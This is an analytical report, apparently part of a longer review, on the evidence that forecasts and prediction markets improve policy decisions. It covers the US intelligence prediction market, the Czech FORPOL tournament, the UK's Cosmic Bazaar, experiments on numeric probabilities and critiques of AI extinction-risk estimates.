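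In 2010 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded shares that would each be worth 100 points if a given event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date, so a share price of 60 points meant a forecast of 60 per cent. The market used points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market attracted an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

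In the same year IARPA began a competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Research teams spent five years looking for the best way to combine probability estimates from members of the public. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They trained their volunteers to avoid common biases and to look up base rates (how often similar events had happened before). They also put volunteers into groups and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records, who were called superforecasters.

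The project then moved the combined forecast further from 50 per cent. In an example from Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an average of 80 per cent becomes 95 per cent. The project did this because each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence and is cautious for that reason, while the group as a whole has seen more. The project's forecasts were at least a third more accurate than those of the other research teams.

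### Were they better than ordinary analysis?

Intelligence reports rarely give numbers, which makes them hard to compare with a prediction market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted each as a question on a prediction market. In an invented example, a report warns of fighting between two groups, and the question is whether, before a given date, a clash will kill at least 100 of their members within a week. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated how likely the reports made each event sound. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with the market's price on the same day.

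On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome (100 if the event happened, 0 if not) by 30 percentage points, and the reports' probabilities missed it by 42. Traders had newer information, because the questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's advantage was largest on the questions with the shortest delays, and most of it remained after the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events. Neither source was well calibrated. The market gave 15 events roughly a 70 per cent chance, and only four of them happened.

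Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the study had never measured the reports' forecasts directly. The readers wrote down their own forecasts just before they interpreted each report, so their opinions could easily have affected their reading. Mandel calculated Brier scores from the same data, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Brier score |
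|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' own forecasts were about as good as the market's, although each reader worked alone. The reports may therefore have done badly only because numbers are hard to extract from them. A score of 0.252 is no better than answering 50 per cent every time. Mandel adds that traders could choose which questions to answer, while analysts usually have to answer the ones they are given.

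His argument that the readers did not keep their own forecasts separate from their interpretations of the reports is weaker. He found a correlation of 0.52 between them, but two informed forecasts of the same events should be correlated even if the readers had interpreted every report perfectly. Mandel proposed a fairer trial, which would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way, so nobody would have to guess what the analysts meant.

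The study shows that many reports were vague. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by at least 50 points. The market gave officials a clearer forecast than the reports did, and perhaps a more accurate one.

### Ten to twenty citations

One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that finished intelligence reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times while it operated. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use ACE's forecasts in a report, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material.

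The count is one person's estimate, and citations may understate the market's influence because an analyst could change her mind after seeing a price and never mention it. This is especially plausible because the agencies' rules for documenting sources made the market's output awkward to cite. Still, 20 citations in ten years is very few for a system that collected 190,000 forecasts.

The market also never became a permanent part of any agency. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research funder's job, and the market's funding ran out in 2020.

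### Why analysts ignored the market

Samotin and colleagues drew five possible explanations from research on technology adoption, risk communication and bureaucracy. Between June 2021 and May 2022 they interviewed 25 people who had produced or read intelligence analysis, with jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. The researchers recorded which explanations each person's answers supported, and most people's answers supported more than one.

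| Explanation | Interviewees | What some of them said |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 15 (60%) | No office was responsible for the tools, and managers disliked risk |
| Lack of interest: officials did not find probabilities useful | 14 (56%) | The forecasts were "interesting, but not immediately relevant" |
| Perceived efficacy: people did not know that the forecasts were accurate | 12 (48%) | "I truly did not know it was valuable at all" |
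| Ease of use: the platforms were too hard to work with | 2 (8%) | Analysts were short of time |
| Lack of transparency: people distrusted methods they could not follow | 2 (8%) | Without the method, people tend to discount the result |

Analysts could lose by using the market. It ignored rank, so a junior analyst could contradict a senior one on equal terms, and one interviewee thought middle managers would fear a record of where they had been wrong. Another argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Under the decision rule in the first section, that is true whenever the official's threshold for acting lies outside that range. But a forecaster who doesn't know the threshold cannot tell which differences matter. (For experiments on how people respond to such numbers, see "Do people decide better when they are given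 numbers?")

Some of the ignorance about accuracy was reasonable. Stastny and Lehner's comparison did not appear until 2018, when the market had two years left.

The percentages in the table are less informative than they look. They come mainly from a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, and people asked that tend to talk about budgets, mandates and powerful supporters. The researchers also counted calls for a high-level "champion" as evidence of lack of interest. Most people who called for one thought it would be enough for a few senior officials to ask for the forecasts, which is much more hopeful than thinking that officials have no use for probabilities.

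The low figure for transparency is also doubtful. When the researchers asked what a report should say alongside a crowd forecast, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were or what evidence they had. Samotin and colleagues accept that people might have said more about such problems if they had used the market more.

The researchers found their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, academic contacts and recommendations from other interviewees, so they heard much more from people who knew about the platforms than from the many analysts who had paid them no attention. The researchers were also not neutral, since Friedman and Horowitz had both published research with Mellers and Tetlock. The interviews record what people believed had gone wrong, which may differ from what actually went wrong.

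Sixty per cent of the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Such a rule would increase the number of citations, but a citation would no longer show that the analyst had found the forecast useful.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, also blames internal politics, and adds that the tournaments themselves were partly at fault. IARPA needed many questions to measure accuracy, so it favored ones that were easy to write and settle over ones that were more relevant to policy. The memo recommends that the officials who will use a forecast help write the question.

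### The Czech ministries

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, had already tried this with civilian officials. From October 2022 to March 2023, it ran FORPOL, a tournament of 54 questions for policymakers, with the forecasting website Metaculus. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* reports that 16 public institutions and ministerial departments were partners. That figure may be too high, because an interim list of 15 partners from Czech Priorities includes a political party's institute, a polling organisation and a charity that teaches women IT skills, and it counts three projects with the education ministry separately.

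Staff first asked each partner what it needed, and only later explained what a good forecasting question looks like. They then held a workshop to turn the partner's topic into two to four questions. The topics included housing for Ukrainian refugees, the demand for teachers, and insolvency. Forecasters had about three weeks for each set of questions, and an average of 72 took part. The partner received a report with the combined probabilities and the forecasters' reasons, followed by a meeting about how to use it. Staff sometimes drafted emails for officials to forward the results to colleagues.

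Officials kept asking questions about the distant future, which were hard to score and less attractive to forecasters. The number of people active each week fell from about 160 to about 40. Staff also felt that working out how a policy would affect the outcome could have been a separate project. Conditional forecasts address this problem (see "How can governments act when forecasts disagree?").

Czech Priorities found it fairly easy to interest officials, but only about a quarter of its promising contacts stayed to the end. A "handful" of partners acted on the forecasts they received. One forecast concerned the redesign of debt relief, where officials were short of staff and under strong pressure from lobbyists. In another case, the Slovak finance ministry asked for the probabilities of extreme economic outcomes to check its own judgement.

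The organisers learned about these uses by staying in touch with their partners. Other partners claimed to have included the forecasts in their policymaking, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. In its summary, Czech Priorities names no decision that would have come out differently without a forecast. It warns other forecasters to expect this, because traceable uses tend to be single decisions with small effects.

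Czech Priorities' best example predates the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the organisation's forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic, and Czech Priorities turned the forecast into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people. It used these in a joint study with another research group on how to integrate the refugees. Several ministries drew on the study to design support for housing, education and employment. Widely circulated estimates at the time were of tens of thousands of arrivals by the end of the year, but the actual number was over 430,000.

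In this case the forecast was about right and officials used it. It probably improved their choices, because a plan for tens of thousands of people would have been far too small. But this is the forecasters' own account, and the ministries would have had to revise a small plan anyway as people kept arriving, so at most the forecast made them do so sooner.

### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened a prediction poll called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Participants may use only public information. The site is unclassified, so they can log in from home. It is also anonymous, which lets a junior official argue with an ambassador.

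The Economist describes one case in which forecasts had an effect. In October 2020, forecasts on the site suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique than people had thought. Others in government then looked more closely, and the warning later proved correct. The magazine also reported that insights from the site were "trickling" into teams working on covid-19 and counter-terrorism, but it did not say what those teams did with them.

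The government does not publish the forecasts' results, as Arc Digital notes, and there seems to be no public evaluation of their accuracy or effect on policy. Cosmic Bazaar has still lasted longer than critics of the American market might have expected. It had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that arranged to ask the same questions as Cosmic Bazaar about several technologies, including AI. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) looked for a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions". Its notice does not mention Cosmic Bazaar, but it shows continued demand for the method.

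One likely reason is that the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment owns and runs Cosmic Bazaar, whereas the American market passed between a council that gave it up and a research funder that did not want to run it.

### AI forecasts and AI policy

In *Powerless Predictions*, written in spring 2025 shortly after AI 2027 appeared, Anton Leicht argues that even the people who take AI forecasts most seriously make little use of them. Some people forecast AI progress and others campaign for laws, he says, but almost nobody uses the forecasts to work out which proposals the campaigners should back, whom they should ally with and when they should act.

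Leicht blames this gap for several defeats that advocates of AI safety suffered after 2023:

- They did not foresee that the growing economic use of AI would change governments' incentives, and the international safety summits failed as a result.
- They did not foresee the polarisation that followed from close ties to political parties, which led to the repeal of President Biden's executive order.
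- They relied on compute thresholds that were becoming less precise, which contributed to the veto of California's SB 1047.
- They exaggerated the near-term danger of misuse and lost credibility.

Some policy professionals say that such planning does happen, but in private. Leicht doubts it, because past campaigns would then have fitted the forecasts better. Others think ten hours of preparation are worth less than one hour of reacting to events. He replies that AI differs from most policy areas because the technology can make a proposal obsolete in the time it takes to write, and politicians have few settled positions on it. He also argues that, because of strong economic and geopolitical pressures, advocates can make progress only in short periods, such as after the first major case of misuse or the first obvious job losses, so organisations have to prepare beforehand.

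Leicht therefore wants each organisation to bet on one prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first should start working with unions now, so that people already trust it on the subject when the losses begin. If it guesses wrong, it may become nearly useless, but other groups will have prepared for other outcomes.

Most of the defeats on his list came from failing to predict politics. The time horizons and benchmark forecasts described earlier predict what AI will be able to do, so an advocate who believed them all would still have had to guess how France or the next American president would behave. Only the problem with compute thresholds follows directly from technical forecasts. His remedy also depends on knowing whether job losses or misuse will come first, and forecasters have been less accurate about how people will use AI than about its test scores.

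The Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes one attempt to do the missing work. The centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition based on its forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template similar to the briefs political leaders receive. The intended reader was an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

Leicht is writing mainly about campaigners, and forecasts of AI do appear in official documents, including Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the findings of SB 53 and the White House's 2016 report on automation, all described earlier. But these cases are weak evidence that forecasts change decisions. The White House's advice did not depend on which estimate was right, and Newsom had other reasons for his veto. Neither his forecast nor the one in SB 53 had a date or a probability, so officials could use them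 without the risk of being shown wrong later. More precise forecasts have so far had less success. By April 2026, those in the study of the EU's compute threshold had not led the European Commission to commit to a change.

### What the used forecasts had in common

Officials mostly used forecasts that arrived while someone was working on a problem the forecasts could help with. Czech ministries needed to plan for refugees, and Slovak officials wanted to check economic judgements they had already made. The American market, by contrast, produced forecasts on hundreds of subjects, and analysts had to find a use for them. In the Czech tournament, partners who chose a topic because it was generally useful, or because it would support an argument they wanted to make, usually lacked a strong enough reason to act on the result.

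Giving officials more than a number also helped. The refugee forecast reached ministries in a study about integration, and Czech partners particularly liked getting the forecasters' reasons, which came in reports of three to ten pages. Policymakers did not want probabilities in only one chapter of a longer document, where they would look out of place. Steven Rieber, who oversees forecasting at IARPA, told The Economist that an official who had assumed a 30 per cent chance of war and hears that it is 70 per cent needs to understand why.

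Asking officials to help write the questions seems to matter less than the American memo suggests. Officials helped write almost all the questions in the Czech tournament, but only a handful of partners acted on the answers. The refugee forecast, which probably had the largest effect, seems to have been the forecasters' own idea.

For AI, this favours forecasts made for a particular task, such as planning a government laboratory's tests for next year. A median date for AGI is harder to use because few officials face a decision that depends on it.

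All of this evidence comes from a few cases, most of which the forecasters reported themselves, and people are more likely to publicise a forecast that officials used than one that officials ignored. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a review process to assess how forecasts influence decisions. A government could make such a review much more informative by asking officials, before they see the forecast, to write down what they intend to do. It could also give forecasts to a random half of the teams facing similar decisions and compare the two halves' choices.

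## Do people decide better when they are given numbers?

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told the president in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion, which failed within three days. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) takes this account from a 1979 history by Peter Wyden, who wrote that Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

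Advisers sometimes leave the probability out altogether. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". A plan with a 20 per cent chance of success would fit that description if every alternative were less likely to succeed, so Obama could not tell from the phrase whether the plan was worth carrying out. A number would have made both reports clearer, but nobody knows whether it would have changed either president's decision.

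Many officials still distrust numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. One common fear is that a figure makes a guess look like a measurement, and so encourages leaders to act on weak evidence. Another is that analysts who think about uncertainty in words will make extra mistakes when they must put their judgements into numbers. Researchers have tested both fears on serving officials.

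### Reading numbers instead of words

For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser wrote short fictional accounts of three decisions: whether to attempt a hostage rescue, launch a drone strike, or help local forces against insurgents. They randomly assigned participants to read the probabilities as words or as percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, the hostages were "likely" (or 65 per cent likely) to be at a compound in Syria. If they were there, special forces were "very likely" (or 80 per cent likely) to bring them out alive. Other versions made the odds better or worse. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

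| Participants | Story | Change in support for acting when they read numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the US National War College | All three, all versions | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| The same group | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 |
| 199 officials at Air University, another US military college | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 Americans recruited online | All three, all versions | −0.45 |

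The Air University officials who read numbers also supported delay more than those who read words, with average support of 4.11 against 3.14.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser conclude that numbers make decision makers less willing to support risky actions, but for officials the evidence comes from a single story. The War College group read three versions of each of three stories, and numbers made a statistically significant difference in only one of the nine, the middle version of the hostage rescue. One such result in nine could easily be luck, but the second group of officials gave almost the same answer, so the effect is probably real for that story. It may not hold for other decisions, since the War College officials' support for helping local forces hardly changed.

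The experiment is more convincing as evidence against the first fear, that percentages make weak evidence look solid. If they did, they should have raised support for acting when the odds were good, but they did not reliably do so in any group.

It is less clear why support fell. Readers of the percentages could multiply 0.65 by 0.8 and see that the hostages had only a 52 per cent chance of coming out alive, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". They may also have thought the raid was more dangerous to civilians. Civilian injuries or deaths were "unlikely" in the verbal version but had a 35 per cent chance in the numerical one. According to an earlier review, which the researchers used elsewhere in the paper, people take "unlikely" to mean about 16 per cent. However, the verbal version included a scale with all seven phrases in order, which might have reduced the difference.

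This matters in practice because an agency that replaced its words with numbers would produce the same effect. But it would mean that the numbers corrected a misunderstanding and did not make anyone think more carefully about risk. The researchers leave open whether the added caution reflects better thinking or a reluctance to base decisions on figures. The hostage story also had no right answer. Caution would have helped Kennedy, but in another case it might leave hostages to die.

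### How much detail words lose

Intelligence agencies could keep using words for probabilities but define each as a numerical range, as the US Director of National Intelligence has done with seven phrases. "Even chance", for example, means 45 to 55 per cent. Friedman, Baker and colleagues estimated how much accuracy forecasts lose on such a scale. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had made on 380 questions about world affairs, replaced each with the midpoint of its range, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. On a scale with only low, medium and high confidence, for instance, every forecast above 67 per cent becomes 83.3 per cent.

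| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The Director's seven phrases | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, such as "we judge" that something is or is not so | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so close to zero. If a forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance to an event that does not happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 7 per cent, about the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the score to 0.0049. That is about twelve times as high, but few decisions would depend on the difference between the two forecasts. The median losses are also much smaller than the averages. For superforecasters, the median loss was 1.7 per cent with the Director's phrases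 and 54.7 per cent with three levels of confidence.

Vague categories clearly lose information, but the seven official phrases lose very little if the writer and the reader agree exactly on what each one means. The calculation assumes that they do, because the researchers rounded the forecasts themselves and nobody had to interpret a word. Real readers often disagree widely, as they did over the intelligence reports described in the previous section. This misunderstanding is probably the main problem with using words, and the rounding study could not measure it.

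Rounding can also hide whether a risk is high enough to act on. On the Director's scale, "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent. In the first section's example, the government should build a testing laboratory if the chance of harm exceeds 30 per cent. An adviser using the scale would call both a 42 per cent chance and a 22 per cent chance "unlikely", but on average building would save £12 million in the first case and lose £8 million in the second.

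The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability, but this skill does not seem limited to unusually gifted people. Education, numerical ability and thinking style barely predicted which other forecasters could make fine distinctions. Those randomly assigned to an hour's training or to teams could make finer ones, which is encouraging for governments that want to train their own staff. But the participants were volunteers who chose to spend their time forecasting, and they made their predictions on average only 76 days before the outcomes were known. The result is weak evidence about five-year forecasts of AI, where there may be no real difference between 40 and 50 per cent.

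### Producing numbers

The second fear is about the people who make the judgements. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the War College officials, and another 1,561 people online, 35 questions about world affairs. Most were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and a few were forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer either in percentages or with one of seven phrases. They converted the phrases into numbers and rounded the percentages to the same seven levels, so that neither format had the advantage of finer detail.

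Officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who answered in words. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50 per cent, compared with 19 for officials who used words, and their extreme answers were often wrong.

Most of the harm came from the least accurate officials. When the researchers left out the worst quarter, the gap shrank to 5 per cent, and among the better half the difference was not significant. The size of the gap also depends on what the phrases mean. For all officials, it is 8 per cent if "almost certain" covers only the very top of the scale, as in the Director's current definitions, and 6 per cent under the meanings people usually give the words. Part of the effect may therefore come from the answer format. Someone who feels sure can type 100 on the numerical form, but the most confident phrase on the other form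 stands for a lower number.

A larger study by Jeffrey Friedman, who worked on both of these papers, suggests that numbers are less responsible for the problem than they seemed. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials studying at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 countries, and about three-quarters were serving military officers.

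The officials who gave numbers were severely overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average official's Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. The statements they rated as more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Officials who answered in words were overconfident too. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32 per cent were false. This study seems to include the War College class from the earlier experiment, so the two are not fully independent.

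Friedman also found that the officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he gave them. He asked some of them for the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. An agency that asks only "Will AI help an amateur build a weapon by 2029?" may therefore get a higher figure than if it also asked for the chance that AI will not. It can easily check this by asking half of its forecasters the opposite question.

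These surveys probably make officials look worse than they are at work. Participants answered 30 to 40 questions quickly, without colleagues or documents. The choice of questions also matters, because people look overconfident on a quiz with many surprising answers. Other researchers scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts had been too cautious. The surveys are better evidence about the first guess an official brings to a meeting than about a finished report.

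### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text with a chart. The text said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the text.

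This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The text made officials less confident, which is useful, but it probably did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a week.

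Friedman advises officials who feel 90 per cent certain to treat that as closer to 60, and to discount other people's confidence in the same way. This is sensible for a colleague's hunch, but it would be a mistake for a pooled forecast from people with a good record, because the Good Judgment Project found that pooling already tends to make forecasts too cautious. An official who cut a well-supported 95 per cent to 60 would discard most of the information in the forecast.

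### When a probability distracts from the stakes

Accurate numbers can still lead to worse choices if people pay too much attention to them. *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality*, by Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten (1993), reports that asking people to judge probabilities can bias the decisions they make next. The experiment used public goods games, in which each player chooses whether to contribute to something the whole group will share. Other researchers have also found that first asking players what they expect the others to do changes how much they contribute.

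In a follow-up study, *The effect of explicit probabilities on decision weights*, Erev and Wallsten (1993) asked people to choose between gambles that depended on events in a video game. One group watched the game and chose, a second estimated the probabilities before choosing, and a third saw the true probabilities instead of the events. The second and third groups paid less attention than the first to how much they could win or lose. They avoided risk more when they stood to gain and took more risk when they stood to lose. The people who made their own estimates also chose gambles with a lower expected profit than those who made none.

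For example, a hypothetical person might choose a certain £50 over a 60 per cent chance of £100, then choose a 60 per cent chance of losing £100 over a certain loss of £50. Each choice leaves her £10 worse off on average than the alternative.

Most safeguards against AI risks resemble the second choice, because the government pays a certain cost now to avoid a possible loss later. If officials behaved like the players, an explicit probability could make them less willing to pay for protection. They might also focus on the 1 per cent figure and give too little weight to the size of the disaster. But an experiment on a video game is weak evidence about policy decisions, and officials who read numbers in the hostage story became more cautious. Advisers can still guard against the problem easily by printing the expected loss next to the probability. For example, "a 1 per cent chance of losing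 £20 billion, or £200 million on average" makes the stakes harder to overlook.

The result is also relevant to the common recommendation that officials write down their own probability before they see a forecast. This makes it easier to tell whether the forecast changed their minds. But writing down a probability may itself change their decision, so anyone who evaluates forecasts needs to separate that effect from the effect of the forecast.

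### Why good outcomes are hard to credit to a forecast

None of these studies tracked the outcome of a government decision. The hostage experiment recorded what officials said they would support in a hypothetical scenario. The rounding study and the surveys measured the accuracy of judgements. The video-game experiment measured how well people's choices turned out, but only within the game.

The Czech refugee forecast comes closer to a test of whether numbers improve decisions, because ministries used it to make real plans. But nobody can observe how the same ministries would have coped without it.

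Single outcomes are also poor evidence about the quality of a decision. The Bay of Pigs invasion had a 70 per cent chance of failing under the chiefs' private estimate and a 30 per cent chance under the more hopeful one, so its failure favours the private estimate by only a little more than two to one. A government that builds the testing laboratory when the chance of harm is 40 per cent has chosen correctly by the decision rule. There is still a 60 per cent chance that the harm would never have come, in which case critics will call the laboratory a waste of money.

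Researchers usually deal with luck by averaging over many cases. That is hard to do with AI laws, because a government passes its main one once, and the next country to pass one faces different companies, courts and models. Comparing decisions made with forecasts to decisions made without them could also mislead, because officials are more likely to ask for a forecast when a problem is hard. Their decisions could then turn out worse than average even if every forecast helped.

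### Judging scenario exercises

Many governments also run scenario planning and other foresight exercises, in which officials work through several possible futures. These are harder to evaluate than forecasts because evaluators cannot calculate a Brier score for a scenario without a probability. A scenario that never happens may still have been useful if it led officials to prepare for something they had overlooked.

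The best-known success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, its planners described a future in which oil producers forced prices up sharply. This happened in 1973, and people often credit the exercise with helping Shell cope better than its rivals. The story is weak evidence of what scenarios usually achieve. People retell it because the scenario came true, and Shell's managers might have adapted well anyway.

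Participants who are asked whether an exercise was useful mostly report whether they enjoyed it, so an evaluator would learn more from their plans. She could collect each team's plan before the exercise and again a month later, then ask specialists who do not know which is which to test both against futures the exercise left out. If an agency later faces one of these futures, she could also measure how quickly it responds. Organisers could randomly assign teams to do the exercise this year or next, and use next year's teams as a comparison.

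War games allow a similar test. In the 2024 AI war games described in RAND's review, participants' advice varied with how much lead time they thought they had. Organisers could randomly give some teams a forecast of powerful AI within three years and others a forecast of fifteen. They would learn how strongly the forecast affects advice, but not whether the advice is good.

### A trial on real decisions

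To find out whether forecasts improve outcomes, a government needs a decision that many teams make separately, with results it can measure within a year or two. Buying AI tools would suit this well, because hundreds of hospitals, councils and benefit offices have to decide whether a product will save enough staff time to justify its price. Forecasters could estimate the probability that it will do so at each site within twelve months.

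The government would then assign the offices at random to one of four groups:

- The first receives the usual briefing.
- The second receives the same briefing and has to write down its own probability before deciding.
- The third receives the briefing with the forecast in words.
- The fourth receives the briefing with the forecast as a number, along with the forecasters' main reasons.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether estimating a probability changes decisions by itself, as it did in the video game. Comparing the last two would show the combined effect of numbers and reasons. A larger trial could separate the two effects by adding a group that gets only the number. The government should assign whole offices to groups, rather than individual officials, because colleagues talk to each other. It should also measure costs and staff time in every office, including those that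 decide not to buy, because forecasts may help most in the offices that were right to refuse.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose that half of the offices make a good decision without a forecast, and 60 per cent do so with one. Detecting this difference with the usual 80 per cent chance of success takes about 390 offices in each group, or nearly 1,600 across all four groups. If officials often ignore the forecasts, the difference will be smaller. Halving it, from 10 percentage points to 5, roughly quadruples the number of offices needed, to almost 1,600 in each group. A smaller country could test only the first and last groups, or combine several rounds of purchases.

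Nobody would lose much by taking part. No one knows whether the forecasts help, so the offices in the first group may not be missing anything. If the forecasts do help, the government can give them to those offices a year later.

A positive result would show that forecasts help officials buy software. It would be weaker evidence about export controls or rules for the most powerful models, where forecasts are less certain and outcomes take longer to appear. For these decisions, a government could at least have several teams work on the same problem before the minister decides, and give the forecast to a random half of them. This would measure the teams' recommendations, not the outcomes, and a few teams would be too few for firm conclusions. But the officials would be working on a real decision, with more time and more at stake than in a survey, and the government could repeat the exercise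 for each large decision.

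## When can an explicit forecast make policy worse?

A trial like this might find that forecasts do harm. The probabilities in the video-game experiment led people to worse choices, and producing numbers can make officials overconfident. Critics of AI forecasting also worry that a number can give a guess more authority than it deserves, that a published forecast can alter the events it describes, and that many AI forecasters stand to gain from what others believe about AI.

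### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote online that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People in the field call such a figure "P(doom)". The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on these figures. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought newer estimates were no more rigorous.

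Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a set of similar drivers, called a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice of data might move the result by 20 per cent. Extinction through AI has no close precedent, so an estimate of its risk depends almost entirely on the comparison chosen. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several comparisons, including the share of the Earth's resources that humans came to control. Estimates based on that comparison run from less than one in ten billion to 50 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6 per cent, but their weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to the largest estimates, is 0.014 per cent.

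A forecaster without past cases can sometimes use a model. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI. Calculations of the brain's computing power, like those in the biological anchors report, rest on much less well-supported assumptions and do not address whether people would lose control of AI.

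That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less. Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites a survey in which the median college graduate gave a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in ___". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Specialists may be harder to sway than the public, but an effect of that size is alarming.

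Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers cannot tell whom to trust from a good track record, because mistakes about rare events barely affect forecasters' scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better Brier score.

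This number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Let *ε* be the lowest figure the cautious forecaster will give, here 0.01. Her Brier score is then worse by *ε*³/3 on average, and the difference has a variance of about *ε*⁴/3 per question. The number of questions needed is

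1.645² × (*ε*⁴/3) / (*ε*³/3)² ≈ 8.1/*ε*² ≈ 81,000,

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives a 95 per cent chance. About 800 questions would be enough if they all concerned events with a true probability below 1 per cent. A large forecasting programme could manage that, so exaggeration of rare events is not undetectable in principle. But the tournament had only 38 resolved questions, and someone who judges rare shipping accidents well may have no insight into human extinction. That second problem is much harder to solve.

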